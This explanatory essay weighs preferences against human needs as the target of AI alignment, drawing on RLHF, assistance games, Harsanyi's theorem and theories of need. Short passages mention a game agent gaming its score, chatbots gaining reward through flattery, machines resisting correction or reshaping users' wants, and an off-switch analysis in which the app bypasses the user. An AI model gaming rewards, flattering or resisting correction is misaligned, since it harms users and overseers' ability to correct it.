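# Preferences or Human Needs as the Target of AI Alignment

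## Preferences, needs and the choice of a target

AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to act in accordance with human intentions or values. Much of the research is about how to train a system to reliably pursue a given goal. A separate question is what that goal should be, and much current work takes it to be satisfying people's preferences. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) describes the usual approach, in which developers infer preferences from behaviour or feedback and then optimize the system to satisfy them. Critics reply that people can want what harms them, and that AI should instead serve human needs, or wellbeing more broadly. The two sides disagree about the alignment target, which is what an AI system ultimately ought to serve, as distinct from the data its designers use to estimate it.

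Suppose a woman with a 6:30 alarm for work opens a video app at 11 p.m. and watches until 2 a.m. The next day she says she wishes she had stopped at midnight. A designer who goes by her behaviour will keep the videos coming until 2. A designer who goes by what she says will build an app that stops, or at least offers to stop, at midnight. A designer who goes by her need for sleep has to count back from the alarm. Adults need at least seven hours of sleep a night, according to a 2017 *Announcement* for Sleep Awareness Week from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, so she should have been asleep by 11:30.

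Her evening is not unusual. In a June 2025 survey of 2,007 US adults commissioned by the American Academy of Sleep Medicine (AASM, 2026), 26% said they prioritize screen time with their phone over the recommended amount of sleep. Among those aged 18 to 24, it was 35%. It is hard to know whether they were confessing a habit or endorsing it.

### Kinds of preference, kinds of need

A preference is a person's ranking of one option above another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences calls it a subjective comparative evaluation of the form "A prefers X to Y". Preferentism is the view that preferences adequately represent people's values and that AI should satisfy them. The woman's case is a problem for a preferentist designer because she has several conflicting preferences about the same evening.

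A revealed preference is one that an observer infers from what a person does. She went on watching, so the observer concludes that she ranked watching above sleep. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares a platform that reasons this way to a party host whose guest has emptied a bowl of potato chips. The guest may love chips and want a refill, or may be hoping that somebody takes the bowl away. In the paper's model, each user has two decision-makers. The impulsive one moves on to the next item whenever the current item appeals to it, and the forward-looking one gets control only when the impulsive one does not react. The platform records the same three-hour session whether the forward-looking decision-maker still wanted to watch or the impulsive one kept deciding first.

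A stated preference is one that a person reports when asked, such as the woman's wish that she had stopped at midnight. Kleinberg and his co-authors side with the forward-looking self, but her stated wish may not be her real preference, because she spoke when the pleasure of the videos was over and only the bad effects were left. At 11:45 the night before, she might have given a different answer.

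An informed preference is what a person would prefer with full information and careful reflection. Nobody can observe it directly. In *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, the philosopher Fumagalli (2025) thinks requiring full information is too demanding. He reserves "ideal" for the preferences of someone with complete information and unlimited cognitive abilities, and defends a more modest version that counts the preferences people are able to form from accurate information and considered judgment. This version is easier to apply to the woman, because she needs to know, for example, how she will feel at her desk, but not everything about sleep.

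The word "need" also has more than one sense. An instrumental need is something a person must have to achieve some end, whatever that end is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Needs in Moral and Political Philosophy* gives the example of an arsonist who needs a match to start a fire, a need that gives no one a reason to supply the match. The woman's need for a charged phone to go on watching has no moral weight of its own either. A categorical need is something a person must have to avoid serious harm. The philosopher David Wiggins holds that this purpose is already part of the word's meaning, so it makes no sense to ask what the thing is needed for. Brian Barry, a political theorist, denied that this special sense exists and held that every need derives its importance from some further end. When critics of preferentism say that AI should serve needs, they mean categorical needs,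 and "need" on its own has that meaning below.

Needs differ from preferences in ways that matter for design. A person can have a need without knowing it or wanting it met, as when a hungry small child refuses food. A need can also be met to the point where nothing more is required for now. After a full night's rest, a person still has the general human need for sleep, but nobody has a reason to offer them a bed. Preferences have no such natural limit, since a person can always rank another video above the last one.

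The seven-hour figure sets a higher standard than this definition does. The health notice describes it as what adults need "to promote optimal health and well-being", but the definition covers only what people need to avoid serious harm. One night of six and a half hours probably does her no serious harm, so on the strict definition she may be able to stop at midnight, or even later, and still meet her need for sleep.

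The dispute over preferences and needs draws on older theories of wellbeing, meaning how well a person's life goes for that person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* sorts them into three families. Hedonists hold that wellbeing is the balance of pleasure over pain. Desire theorists hold that a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want, and many add that the wants must be informed. Economists usually follow this view, which they call preference satisfaction. Objective-list theorists hold that certain things, such as friendship, knowledge or health, are good for people whether or not they enjoy or want them, and some include an item because it meets a basic need. All three kinds of theorist could judge the 2 a.m. finish bad for her. The hedonist would point to a miserable morning, the desire theorist to what she would have chosen with that morning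 in view, and the objective-list theorist to her health. They disagree more clearly about stranger cases, such as a brilliant mathematician who is fully informed about her options and wants above all to count blades of grass. A desire theorist has to accept that counting grass is the best life for her. None of these theories settles whether others may interfere, since a person can hold a demanding view of the good life and still oppose all interference with people who live differently.

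### Gabriel's list of targets

*Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020), by a philosopher at DeepMind, distinguishes six possible targets. Later writers start from this list more often than from any other. The right-hand column applies each target to the video app.

| Target | The system does what ... | The video app at midnight |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | the person instructs it to do | Plays on until she presses stop |
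| Expressed intentions | the person intends it to do | Stops after one video if she said "just one more" and meant it |
| Revealed preferences | her behaviour reveals that she prefers | Plays on, because she always watches |
| Informed preferences | she would want if she were rational and informed | Stops when she would have chosen to, with the morning in view |
| Interest or wellbeing | is best for her, objectively speaking | Weighs her sleep against whatever good the videos do her |
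| Values | it morally ought to do, as the individual or society defines it | Follows a moral principle, for instance that adults may run their own evenings if they harm nobody else |

Gabriel considers objections to each target in turn. Machines can take instructions too literally. An agent trained to maximize its score in a boat-racing game went round in circles collecting points and never finished the race. Intentions are a better target, but people can intend foolish and harmful things. Revealed preferences pose a technical problem because many different reward functions would make the same behaviour optimal, so behaviour alone cannot determine what a person wants. They also pose moral problems. People prefer things that harm them, through ignorance or addiction for example. They have preferences about how other people should live, some of them malicious. Their preferences are also often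 adaptive, shaped by a lack of options, as when a person who has been poor for a long time stops hoping for more. Information and better reasoning remove some of these errors but not all of them, because, as Hume argued, a perfectly informed and rational agent can still have self-destructive ends.

Needs fall under the fifth entry on Gabriel's list, interest or wellbeing, which includes whatever fulfils human needs, makes lives go well and supports flourishing. He mentions health, shelter, education, autonomy and social relationships. The category is wide enough to include both the view that AI should make sure the woman gets enough sleep to function and the view that it should steer her towards a richer life than one of short videos. The second view requires far more of the app and assumes far more about her. A needs theorist defends only the less demanding part of this category.

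Gabriel himself favours values over interests, in the form of principles that people with different moral beliefs could accept as fair. Having an interest in something does not entitle a person to it (stealing may be in my interest, as he puts it), and interests alone do not determine how a system should trade one person's claims against another's. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) objects that Gabriel's definition of values is too vague to put into practice, and proposes defining them as the criteria people use in choosing, excluding those that are merely instrumental.

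The list is still in use, for instance in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), but in practice researchers often don't distinguish between its entries. According to *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), they rarely address the difference between values and preferences explicitly. Its example is InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI asked annotators to consider whether answers were helpful, honest and harmless, then combined their judgments into a single reward signal. That signal doesn't show whether an annotator marked an answer down because it was dull or because it was dangerous.

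### Target, evidence and constraint

To say that an AI system should "take account of" preferences, or of needs, leaves open what work they do inside it. One can write a designer's problem as choosing a design $d$ to solve

$$\max_{d}\ \mathbb{E}[\,T(d)\mid E\,]\quad\text{subject to}\quad C(d)\ge c,$$

where $T$ is the target, $E$ is the evidence about how well a design serves it, and $C$ is something that must not fall below a minimum $c$, however much of the target the designer would gain by letting it fall. Preferences can stand in any of these three places, and so can needs.

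The difference between target and evidence comes from welfare economics. Fumagalli's theory treats preferences as the target, $T$, so satisfying a person's informed preferences makes that person better off by definition. *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics* (Hausman and McPherson, 2009) treats them as evidence, $E$. Hausman and McPherson argue that welfare cannot simply be preference satisfaction, because people sometimes don't pursue their own interests, and false beliefs can lead them to prefer what is worse for them. They argue that preferences are still reliable indicators of welfare when people are concerned with their own interests and are reasonably good judges of what will serve them. The woman in the video case is presumably watching for her own sake, but few people would call her a good judge at 1 a.m. Sarch (2015), in *Hausman and McPherson on Welfare Economics and Preference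 Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, replied that this strategy does not yet fully solve the economists' problem. The strategy still shows that a company can log every click without being committed to preferentism, because clicks may only be a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for some target other than preferences. Needs can also be evidence of preferences. The woman's need for sleep is a fairly good reason to think that, on reflection, she would prefer to stop.

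A constraint limits the pursuit of a target without replacing it. Gabriel treats human interests partly as a constraint, a rough boundary that AI should not cross. In February 2026, the European Commission took the preliminary view that TikTok needs to change its basic design, for example by adding effective screen-time breaks, including at night. Such breaks would act as a constraint because they would apply whatever TikTok's recommender otherwise optimizes.

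Constraints can come from preferences as well as needs. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) tests travel recommenders on 250 simulated people in a simulated city. One recommender uses engagement signals such as popularity and proximity, with no welfare check. Others first filter the suggestions, in one case by the probability that a suggestion has positive utility for the person and in another by minimizing regret. An ideal recommender with perfect knowledge of each person's true preferences sets the upper bound on welfare. So "welfare" here still means the satisfaction of preferences, and the filters use it to limit a system that otherwise follows engagement. One could also make the need the target and the preference the constraint, by building an app that aims to protect the woman's sleep but may never lock her out if she insists on watching.

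Much of the apparent disagreement disappears once people specify what role they think needs should play. "AI should serve needs" can mean that needs should replace preferences as the target. It can also mean that a system should satisfy preferences as long as nobody goes without something essential, a much weaker claim that many defenders of preferences could probably accept.

### The same data, a different target

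Suppose two designers have the woman's complete viewing history, her comments the next day and the best sleep research. They might still disagree about what she wants, just as the host at the party might misread the guest. In that case more data would help, such as asking her at different hours, or letting her set a limit in advance and seeing whether she keeps it.

Now suppose the designers settle even this. They agree that when a new series comes out she would, informed and after careful reflection, rather watch until 2 and be exhausted at work, and would do so often enough to damage her health. One concludes that the app should keep playing, because this is what she wants on reflection. The other concludes that it should not help her ruin her health. More data about her will not settle their disagreement, because it is about what the app is for, not about any fact of the case. Großmann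 (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, calls the choice of target a normative problem and distinguishes it from the epistemic problem of finding out what people in fact want. Gabriel draws the practical consequence that AI cannot become ethical just by learning from people's existing choices, because those people could be mistaken.

Even if designers don't state the normative problem, their systems will embody some answer to it. Khosrowi and Beck (2026) argue in *Like It or Not* that research on recommender systems commonly justifies them as satisfying users' preferences, but lacks a coherent account of how preference, choice and welfare are related.

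The choice between preferences and needs depends largely on three disputed points. One is whether people's preferences match what is good for them. If informed preferences nearly always do, the woman who would knowingly ruin her health is mainly of theoretical interest, and an app that serves informed preferences will protect its user's sleep in almost every real case. If they often do not, perhaps because people adapt to bad circumstances or because the app has shaped what they want, the preferentist has a serious problem.

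Another question is whether serving needs is paternalistic. Paternalism is interfering with a person's choices, without consent, for that person's own good. An app that locks at 11:30 against her will is a clear case. It is much less clear that an app interferes with her choices when it only turns off autoplay, or asks her in the afternoon what time she would like to stop.

The last question is whether anyone can identify needs well enough to build a system around them. Nearly everyone agrees that people need sleep, but a system also requires an amount, a threshold below which the harm counts as serious, and some knowledge of the particular person, who may do well on six hours or may work nights and sleep until noon.

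## The case for aligning AI with preferences

Researchers assume preferentism more often than they defend it, and its clearest statement comes from critics. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, break it into four theses:

1. People behave approximately as if they were maximizing the satisfaction of their preferences, and a utility or reward function can represent those preferences.
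2. Rational agency consists in maximizing expected utility, and designers should build and analyse AI systems by that standard.
3. An AI system aligned with one person should act so as to maximize the satisfaction of that person's preferences.
4. An AI system aligned with several people should act so as to maximize the satisfaction of their aggregate preferences.

A utility function gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the person prefers. Expected utility is the average of those numbers, weighted by how likely each outcome is.

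Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe the theses as a cluster of views and think that most approaches to alignment assume at least two of them. A person can hold some without the others. For instance, a designer might want an app to satisfy the woman's preferences about her evening but think her behaviour at 1 a.m. is a poor guide to them. That designer accepts the third thesis but has doubts about the first.

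### How much alignment research relies on preferences

Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, tried to measure how common these assumptions are. They started from four highly cited papers on training AI with human feedback, including the InstructGPT paper, and collected 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite them. They discarded those that mention value alignment only in passing, which left 94. Two annotators read each paper and answered 13 questions about it, such as whether it defines value and whether it treats values as revealed preferences or as prescribed principles.

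They found that 79% of the papers neither define nor describe values. As a proxy for values, 82% use preferences and 9% use principles. About 90% treat values as measurable, 87% use utility maximization, and 91% don't name a particular group whose values the system should follow.

The 82% figure probably overstates how much alignment research as a whole uses preferences, because all four starting papers are about learning from human feedback and the papers that cite them were likely to use preferences. The paper reports average annotator agreement of about 85%, but its figures for individual questions average about 70%. Agreement was higher than 70% on the questions behind the main findings, at 85.5% on preferences versus principles and 75% on whether a paper defines value. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a separate review of 172 papers, also found that definitions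 of value alignment are often shallow or missing.

Some researchers who rely on preferences make only modest claims for them. Smart and colleagues note that the InstructGPT paper describes its method as aligning the model with the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly its labelers and researchers, rather than with human values more broadly. The paper does not argue that preferences are the right target.

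### Russell's proposal

The best-known defender of preferences is Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a standard AI textbook. He starts by criticizing what he calls the standard model of building AI, in which people give a machine a fixed objective to optimize. This works for chess, but outside such artificial settings people can almost never specify what they want completely and correctly. A capable machine with a slightly wrong objective may also resist correction. His everyday example is a social media feed that maximizes clicks, which can get more of them by making its users more predictable than by showing them what they like.

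In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell proposes three principles. The machine's only objective is to realize human preferences as fully as possible. It starts out uncertain what those preferences are. Its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour.

Both "preferences" and "behaviour" have broader meanings here than a video company would give them. Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, defines preferences as rankings of "lotteries over complete futures", where a lottery is a set of possible outcomes with their probabilities. He counts inaction, requests, permissions, artifacts and social structures as behaviour, along with choices. So the woman's three hours of viewing, her 6:30 alarm and her remark the next day are all evidence of her preferences. The app should try to satisfy her ranking of whole futures, each with its late night and the consequences.

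Russell also doesn't think that people reliably act on their preferences. A machine that assumed a losing chess player was perfectly rational would have to conclude that the player wanted to lose. To avoid this, it needs a model of how people make mistakes.

### From choices to utilities

The most common such model in alignment research is Boltzmann rationality, named after a distribution in physics. It gives the probability that a person makes a choice $c$ as

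$$P(c)\propto \exp\big(\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U(c)]\big),$$

where $\mathbb{E}[U(c)]$ is the expected utility of the choice and $\beta$ measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At $\beta=0$ the person chooses at random. As $\beta$ grows towards infinity, they always choose the best option. In between they make mistakes, mostly when the options are close in value.

Suppose a viewer can watch a short clip, A, or a film, B, and picks A 80% of the time. Dividing one probability by the other removes the constant of proportionality:

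$$\frac{P(A)}{P(B)}=\exp\big(\beta\,[U(A)-U(B)]\big)=\frac{0.8}{0.2}=4.$$

Taking logarithms gives $U(A)-U(B)=\ln 4/\beta$. With $\beta=1$, the inferred gap is about 1.39 in favour of the clip.

The size of the inferred gap depends on the assumed value of $\beta$. The choices determine only the product of $\beta$ and the gap, so with $\beta=2$ the same choices would give a gap of 0.69. The gap also reflects how consistently the viewer chooses, which may have little to do with how much the choice matters. Someone who picks one brand of salt 99% of the time has an inferred gap of 4.6 with $\beta=1$, but may hardly care which salt they use.

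The model stays popular partly because it is convenient. If a third option is exactly as appealing as the film, the odds become 4:1:1, so the viewer picks the clip 67% of the time and each alternative 17%, and the odds between the clip and the film stay at 4:1. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, who want researchers to replace the model, also list its theoretical justifications. It can be derived as the distribution that assumes least beyond certain constraints from observed behaviour, or as the behaviour of someone for whom finding the best option takes effort. The model does not capture the systematic mistakes that psychologists have documented, which limits what anyone can infer from choices.

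### Reward models

The same mathematics underlies reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method that OpenAI used for InstructGPT. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), people watched pairs of short video clips of an AI agent. They marked which clip they preferred, or marked the two as equally good or impossible to compare. The researchers left out the pairs that people could not compare. For a chatbot, annotators compare two answers to the same prompt.

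A reward model then learns to give each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ a score $r(x,y)$. Training minimizes

$$-\ln \sigma\big(r(x,y_{\text{chosen}})-r(x,y_{\text{rejected}})\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

where $\sigma$ turns the difference between two scores into the predicted probability that an annotator chooses the first answer. If the scores start out equal, the prediction is 50%. Each comparison pushes the score of the chosen answer up and that of the rejected answer down. If 80 of 100 annotators choose the first answer, the average loss is lowest when the gap reaches 1.39, the same figure as for the viewer and the clip. In a second stage, developers train the chatbot to produce answers that score well.

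Only differences between scores are meaningful, because adding ten to every score would leave every prediction the same. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore warns against reading a raw score as an absolute utility. The 2017 paper compares the scores to chess ratings, where a player rated about 240 points above an opponent has an expected score of 80% against them, but the gap doesn't measure either player's absolute skill.

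Developers who use RLHF collect annotators' comparisons of responses as evidence of what people prefer, then train the chatbot as if the resulting score were the target. Annotators make mistakes, and some like flattery, so a chatbot can raise its score without becoming more useful.

### Assistance games

Russell's alternative keeps preferences as the target and treats all feedback as evidence about them. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which Russell co-wrote, formalized the idea as what researchers now call an assistance game. A human and a machine act in the same environment and receive the same reward, $R(s,a^H,a^R;\theta)$, which depends on the state of the world $s$, their actions $a^H$ and $a^R$, and a parameter $\theta$ that describes what the human wants. The human knows $\theta$, while the machine has only a probability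 distribution over its possible values, which it updates as it watches the human act.

Suppose a video assistant starts with even odds on two hypotheses: the viewer prefers clips and picks one 80% of the time, or she prefers films and picks a clip only 20% of the time. After she picks one clip, the probability that she prefers clips is 80%, and after two in a row it is 94%. The assistant makes recommendations while it is still learning what she prefers. It can also ask her, and she can choose partly to influence what it learns, for instance by skipping a clip she would quite enjoy so as not to get a hundred more like it. RLHF usually has no such exchange, because the annotators finish their work before the user arrives.

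Uncertainty also gives the machine a reason to accept being stopped. Suppose the app could start another film. The evidence suggests a 60% chance that she wants it, which would make playing it worth +1 to her, and a 40% chance that she would rather stop, which would make it worth −1. Playing it without asking has an expected value of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. If the app asks first and she always answers correctly, the film plays only when she wants it, and the expected value is 0.6. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) analyses the more general case of a robot that a human may want to switch off, and finds that the robot has an incentive to allow this if it is uncertain about the human's preferences.

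The app's incentive to ask depends on her being a good enough judge. If she gives the wrong answer with probability $e$, asking is worth $0.6-e$, and when $e$ is above 0.4 the app satisfies her preferences better by playing the film without asking. In this calculation, the app defers to her because her answer is informative, not because she has a right to decide.

For years researchers could solve assistance games only in toy settings. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, scaled them up to house-building in the video game Minecraft, with more than $10^{400}$ possible goals. Only the player can see the house plan. In one episode the assistant built the walls too high, and after the player broke a single block, it removed the rest of the excess. In simulation, a model of a human player completed 71% of the house in 200 building actions when working alone, and 80% in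 158 actions with the assistant. Human participants also needed fewer actions with the assistant, and rated it nearly as helpful as an expert human.

This is good evidence that a machine can learn what someone wants while helping them get it. But a Minecraft player has a fixed plan, and whether the house is good for them is not in question. The theory usually makes similar assumptions. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) assumes the human knows the objective. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) lets the human's preferences change from round to round, but fixes the whole sequence before play begins, so the assistant can't alter them. A video app might well alter its users' preferences, and a machine could satisfy people more easily by gradually changing what they want. Russell lists this among the problems he has not solved.

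### Harsanyi's theorem

A system that serves many people has to weigh their preferences against each other. As Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recount, the technical argument for simply adding them up appeals to a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. It assumes that:

- each person's preferences satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, consistency conditions under which a person chooses as if maximizing expected utility (one is that anybody who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C);
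- the system's ranking of outcomes satisfies the same axioms;
- if everybody prefers one prospect to another, the system does too;
- everybody, including the system, uses the same probabilities.

It follows that the system's utility function must be a weighted sum of the individual ones,

$$U(x)=w_1U_1(x)+w_2U_2(x)+\dots+w_nU_n(x),$$

with weights that do not depend on the outcome $x$.

An example shows why other rules fail. An assistant is choosing a film for Ann and Ben. It can toss a coin and play the winner's favourite, worth 1 to the winner and 0 to the loser, or play a compromise worth 0.4 to each. Both prefer the coin toss, which has an expected value of 0.5 for each. Suppose the assistant ranks outcomes by how well the worse-off person does. The coin toss always leaves somebody with 0, so the assistant plays the compromise, even though both prefer the toss. An assistant that adds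 their utilities gets 1 for the coin toss and 0.8 for the compromise, so it tosses the coin. An egalitarian might reply that Ann and Ben's agreement before the toss does nothing for the loser afterwards, and reject the unanimity condition for that reason.

The theorem does not specify the weights. Harsanyi argued separately that they should be equal, since an impartial person would judge as if equally likely to be anyone. But equal weights mean little unless the utilities are on a common scale, because doubling all of Ann's utilities doubles her influence on the sum without changing her preferences.

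Some of the theorem's assumptions can be relaxed. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) proves that small violations of unanimity still lead to something close to a weighted sum. The assumption of shared probabilities is a more serious problem, because people disagree about facts as well as about what they want. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) points out that the theorem fails when each person uses their own probabilities.

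Alignment researchers use the theorem to support the fourth thesis, that a system serving several people should satisfy their aggregate preferences. The theorem does not justify how developers pool annotators' comparisons in RLHF. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a proof that this pooling is equivalent to the Borda count, a voting rule that scores options by their place in each voter's ranking, without accounting for how strongly the voter feels. The theorem also does not show that preferences are the right thing to add up. If each $U_i$ ranked futures by how well they met a person's needs, and those rankings satisfied the same conditions, the theorem would still apply and the system would maximize a weighted sum of need satisfaction.

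### Four reasons to serve preferences

The most familiar argument is that people usually know their own lives best. The woman knows whether those three hours were the only time she had to herself all week, and whether the next day's shift is an easy one. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that ordinary people know their own feelings and circumstances far better than anybody else can. People's choices reflect this knowledge even when they can't put it into words. This is a strong reason to consult the woman's preferences, but they could still be evidence of her wellbeing rather than the target, as Hausman and McPherson hold.

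Russell puts more weight on neutrality between ways of life. In a passage from his book *Human Compatible*, quoted by Gardels in *Human-Compatible AI*, he explains that he avoids the word "values" because it suggests installing a moral system of his own choosing in the machine. He wants machines to predict "which life that person would prefer", using a separate model for each person on Earth if necessary. A monk and a nightclub owner would get help with different lives, and no engineer would have to decide which was better. When Gardels objected that cultures have incompatible values, Russell replied that an AI maximizing the sum of everybody's utilities would reflect communitarian values in decisions that affected only communitarians, and individualist values in decisions that affected only individualists. Decisions that affect both groups involve trade-offs no matter who makes them.

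Defenders of this neutrality accept that it has limits. Russell says that one person's right to life outweighs another's religious conviction that the first person must be killed. Harsanyi wanted to leave antisocial preferences, such as sadism and envy, out of the sum. Somebody has to decide which preferences to exclude, and cannot do it just by counting preferences. Still, a system that refuses to help with murder and otherwise lets people live as they like takes sides on far fewer questions than one with a theory of the good life.

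A third argument concerns authority. Russell holds that people are entitled to pursue their own objectives and that machines have no such entitlement, so a machine should pursue ours. If an app worked towards its designer's idea of a good evening, the designer would be choosing the woman's goals for her. The decision is hers even if she is wrong about what is good for her. The argument therefore requires more than the assistance game provides, because in that game the machine defers to her only while her answers are reliable enough. A designer who wants to protect her authority unconditionally needs a separate constraint, such as a rule that the app always stops when told to. An app that aimed to improve her sleep rather than satisfy her preferences could have the same rule, so the argument supports her control over the app more directly than it supports preferences as the target.

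Preferences also have the practical advantage that machines can learn them from data. Gabriel credits revealed preferences with three merits, even though he rejects them as the target: a system has access to the relevant data, it can respond to situations as they arise, and welfare economists have studied the approach in depth. Comparisons are also cheap to collect, and people often find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to score either one. Engineers can't use a target for which they have no evidence. But a company with billions of logged clicks has an obvious motive to believe that clicks show what people want. The abundance of data, like people's knowledge of their own lives, is a reason to consult preferences, while neutrality and authority come closer to being reasons to serve them.

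### Informed preferences

Defenders of preferences do not have to defend everything people choose. Harsanyi, for example, wanted to add up only people's "true" preferences, meaning informed preferences formed in a state of mind suited to rational choice.

The philosopher Peter Railton refined the idea in 1986. He held that what is good for a person is what a fully informed and clear-thinking version of that person would want them to want in their actual situation. In his example, a traveller called Lonnie feels ill and craves milk. He doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. A version of Lonnie who understood his condition would want him to want clear fluids.

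It matters that Railton's informed self is advising the actual person. An idealized version of the woman, with perfect self-control, would have no use for an app that stops at midnight, because she could stop whenever she liked. But she would know that the actual woman cannot, and would want her to have the limit. A theory based on what the idealized woman would choose for herself would wrongly imply that the actual woman has no use for the limit either.

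Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI safety, extended the approach to humanity as a whole in 2004. Under his proposal, coherent extrapolated volition, a superintelligent AI would act on what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and had grown up further together, and only where their extrapolated wishes agreed. In his simplest example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Somebody who knows this and hands him box B overrides his request but gives him what he wants. Yudkowsky's proposal extends this reasoning much further, to wishes that nobody yet has.

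The case for aligning AI with preferences is strongest when the target is informed preferences, because these correct for the ignorance, haste and bad reasoning behind many of the critics' examples. What is good for a person still depends on their own concerns, so a monk's informed preferences will probably still be those of a monk. It is harder to say whether information and reflection correct enough, particularly for people whose wants have adapted to deprivation.

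Engineers can already put parts of this idea into practice. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, who regard informed preferences as a partial solution, describe systems that allow for a person's false beliefs and aim at what the person would want if better informed. They suggest that better models of people as reasoners with limited time could extend this to what a person would want after more thought. But aiming at informed preferences loses some of the practical advantage that made preferences attractive, because, as Gabriel points out, the designer has to apply a corrective filter to the preferences people actually show. A company can check its prediction of what the woman will watch next against its logs, but it has no comparable record of what she would have wanted with full information.

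## The case for aligning AI with needs

An app that serves informed preferences has to estimate what the woman would want if she knew more and thought longer. Needs theorists start by asking what happens to her if she goes without something. Whether she can work, drive and stay well on five hours of sleep depends on her body and circumstances, and a designer can investigate that without knowing what she would choose after thinking it over.

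Philosophers worked out much of the case for needs in the 1980s and 1990s, mostly with welfare states and global poverty in mind. Little of it is about software, so a designer has to judge which parts apply to AI.

### Going without

On Wiggins's analysis, a person needs something if they cannot escape harm without it. Colton (2023), in *To Have a Need*, restates this in terms of possible futures. Let $F$ be the futures realistically open to a person, $U$ the futures in $F$ in which she comes to no harm, and $X$ the futures in $F$ in which she has a certain thing. She needs that thing if

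$$U\neq\varnothing\quad\text{and}\quad U\subseteq X.$$

A person needs something if at least one future without harm is realistically open to her and she has the thing in every such future. Somebody with type 1 diabetes needs insulin because they get it in every future in which they stay well. Futures that would take a miracle or a serious wrong normally don't count as realistically open. A person without shoes therefore needs money to buy some, even though stealing a pair would also keep her feet dry.

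The woman needs sleep in this sense, because she would come to harm in any future in which she stopped sleeping. She does not need the video app, since she could delete it and be fine. Wiggins gives moral weight to what he calls vital needs. Sleep meets his three conditions for a vital need: going without it does grave harm, the person cannot easily change the need for it, and hardly anything else will do instead.

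Colton argues that Wiggins's account is inadequate because any theory of need has to cover danger as well as harm. People need seat belts, even though a driver without one will probably get home safely. On the strict definition, the driver didn't need one, because that safe trip is a future with no seat belt and no harm. Colton therefore adds a probabilistic analysis, on which people also need things that make harm less likely. This matters for a video app because the woman will probably get through one day on five hours of sleep, but she is less safe on the road than she would be after seven.

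Philosophers also differ over what counts as harm, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several answers. Harry Frankfurt's answer depends on whether a need arises from a desire and whether the person could give up that desire. Someone who needs a phone charger only because she feels like watching more videos has no special claim to one. A person does have such a claim if the need doesn't arise from a desire, like a sick person's need for medicine, or if she cannot give up the desire, as in an addiction. The second case is awkward for a designer because it implies that a truly compulsive viewer has a morally important need for the next video.

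David Braybrooke identifies needs by asking what people must have to function as citizens, parents, householders and workers. His list includes recreation, companionship and periodic rest, so both the woman's sleep and her videos could serve needs. David Miller holds that a person suffers harm if she cannot live a minimally decent life in her own society. By this standard, food is a need everywhere, while literacy is a need in any technologically advanced society. A smartphone may likewise now be a need in places where nobody needed one in 1990.

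### Health and autonomy

*A theory of human need* (Doyal and Gough, 1991) presents the most developed theory of needs. As restated in *Climate Change and Sustainable Welfare* (Gough, 2014), the theory starts from the fact that people have very different goals. Whatever their goals, people can pursue them only by taking part in some form of social life. In this theory, serious harm is whatever fundamentally disables a person from pursuing their goals. This is different from feeling anxious or unhappy, since an anxious or unhappy person may still pursue their goals perfectly well.

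To act, people must be alive and physically able, and they must be able to form aims and work out how to achieve them. Doyal and Gough conclude that everybody has two basic needs, physical health and autonomy. By autonomy they mean the ability to make informed choices about what to do and how to do it. Autonomy depends on a person's mental health, their understanding of their culture and what it expects of them, and their real opportunities to do things that matter in any society, such as working or raising children.

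This reasoning weakens one of the main arguments for preferences. Russell wanted machines to help a monk and a nightclub owner without judging between their lives. A machine guided by Doyal and Gough's theory could do this too, because both need health and autonomy to live as they choose.

Health and autonomy are too abstract to build a system around, so Doyal and Gough derive eleven intermediate needs from them. An item belongs on the list if it contributes to health or autonomy in every culture.

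| Mainly for physical health | Mainly for autonomy |
|---|---|
| Nutritious food and clean water | A secure childhood |
| Protective housing | Significant primary relationships |
| A safe work environment | Physical security |
| A safe physical environment | Economic security |
| Safe birth control and child-bearing | Appropriate education |
| Appropriate health care | |

Doyal and Gough's list leaves out sexual relationships because some people live healthy, autonomous lives without them. It also leaves out sleep, which seems to meet their test for a need. This is not a serious objection, since they expect scientific knowledge and people's own experience to keep improving the list. But a designer who copied the list as it stands would overlook the woman's problem.

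The theory also defines two levels of health and autonomy that count as enough. Soper's review of the book, *A Theory of Human Need*, describes the lower level, the participation optimum, as the health and autonomy people need to choose their activities within their own culture. The higher level, the critical optimum, also enables them to compare their culture's rules with others, work to change them and, in the extreme case, leave for another culture. This requires political freedom as well as personal ability. In practice, Gough sets the standard by the best results any country has achieved, citing the Scandinavian countries as good examples. For poorer countries, he uses the best results at a similar level of development. In the late 1980s, those came from Costa Rica among middle-income countries and Sri Lanka among poor ones.

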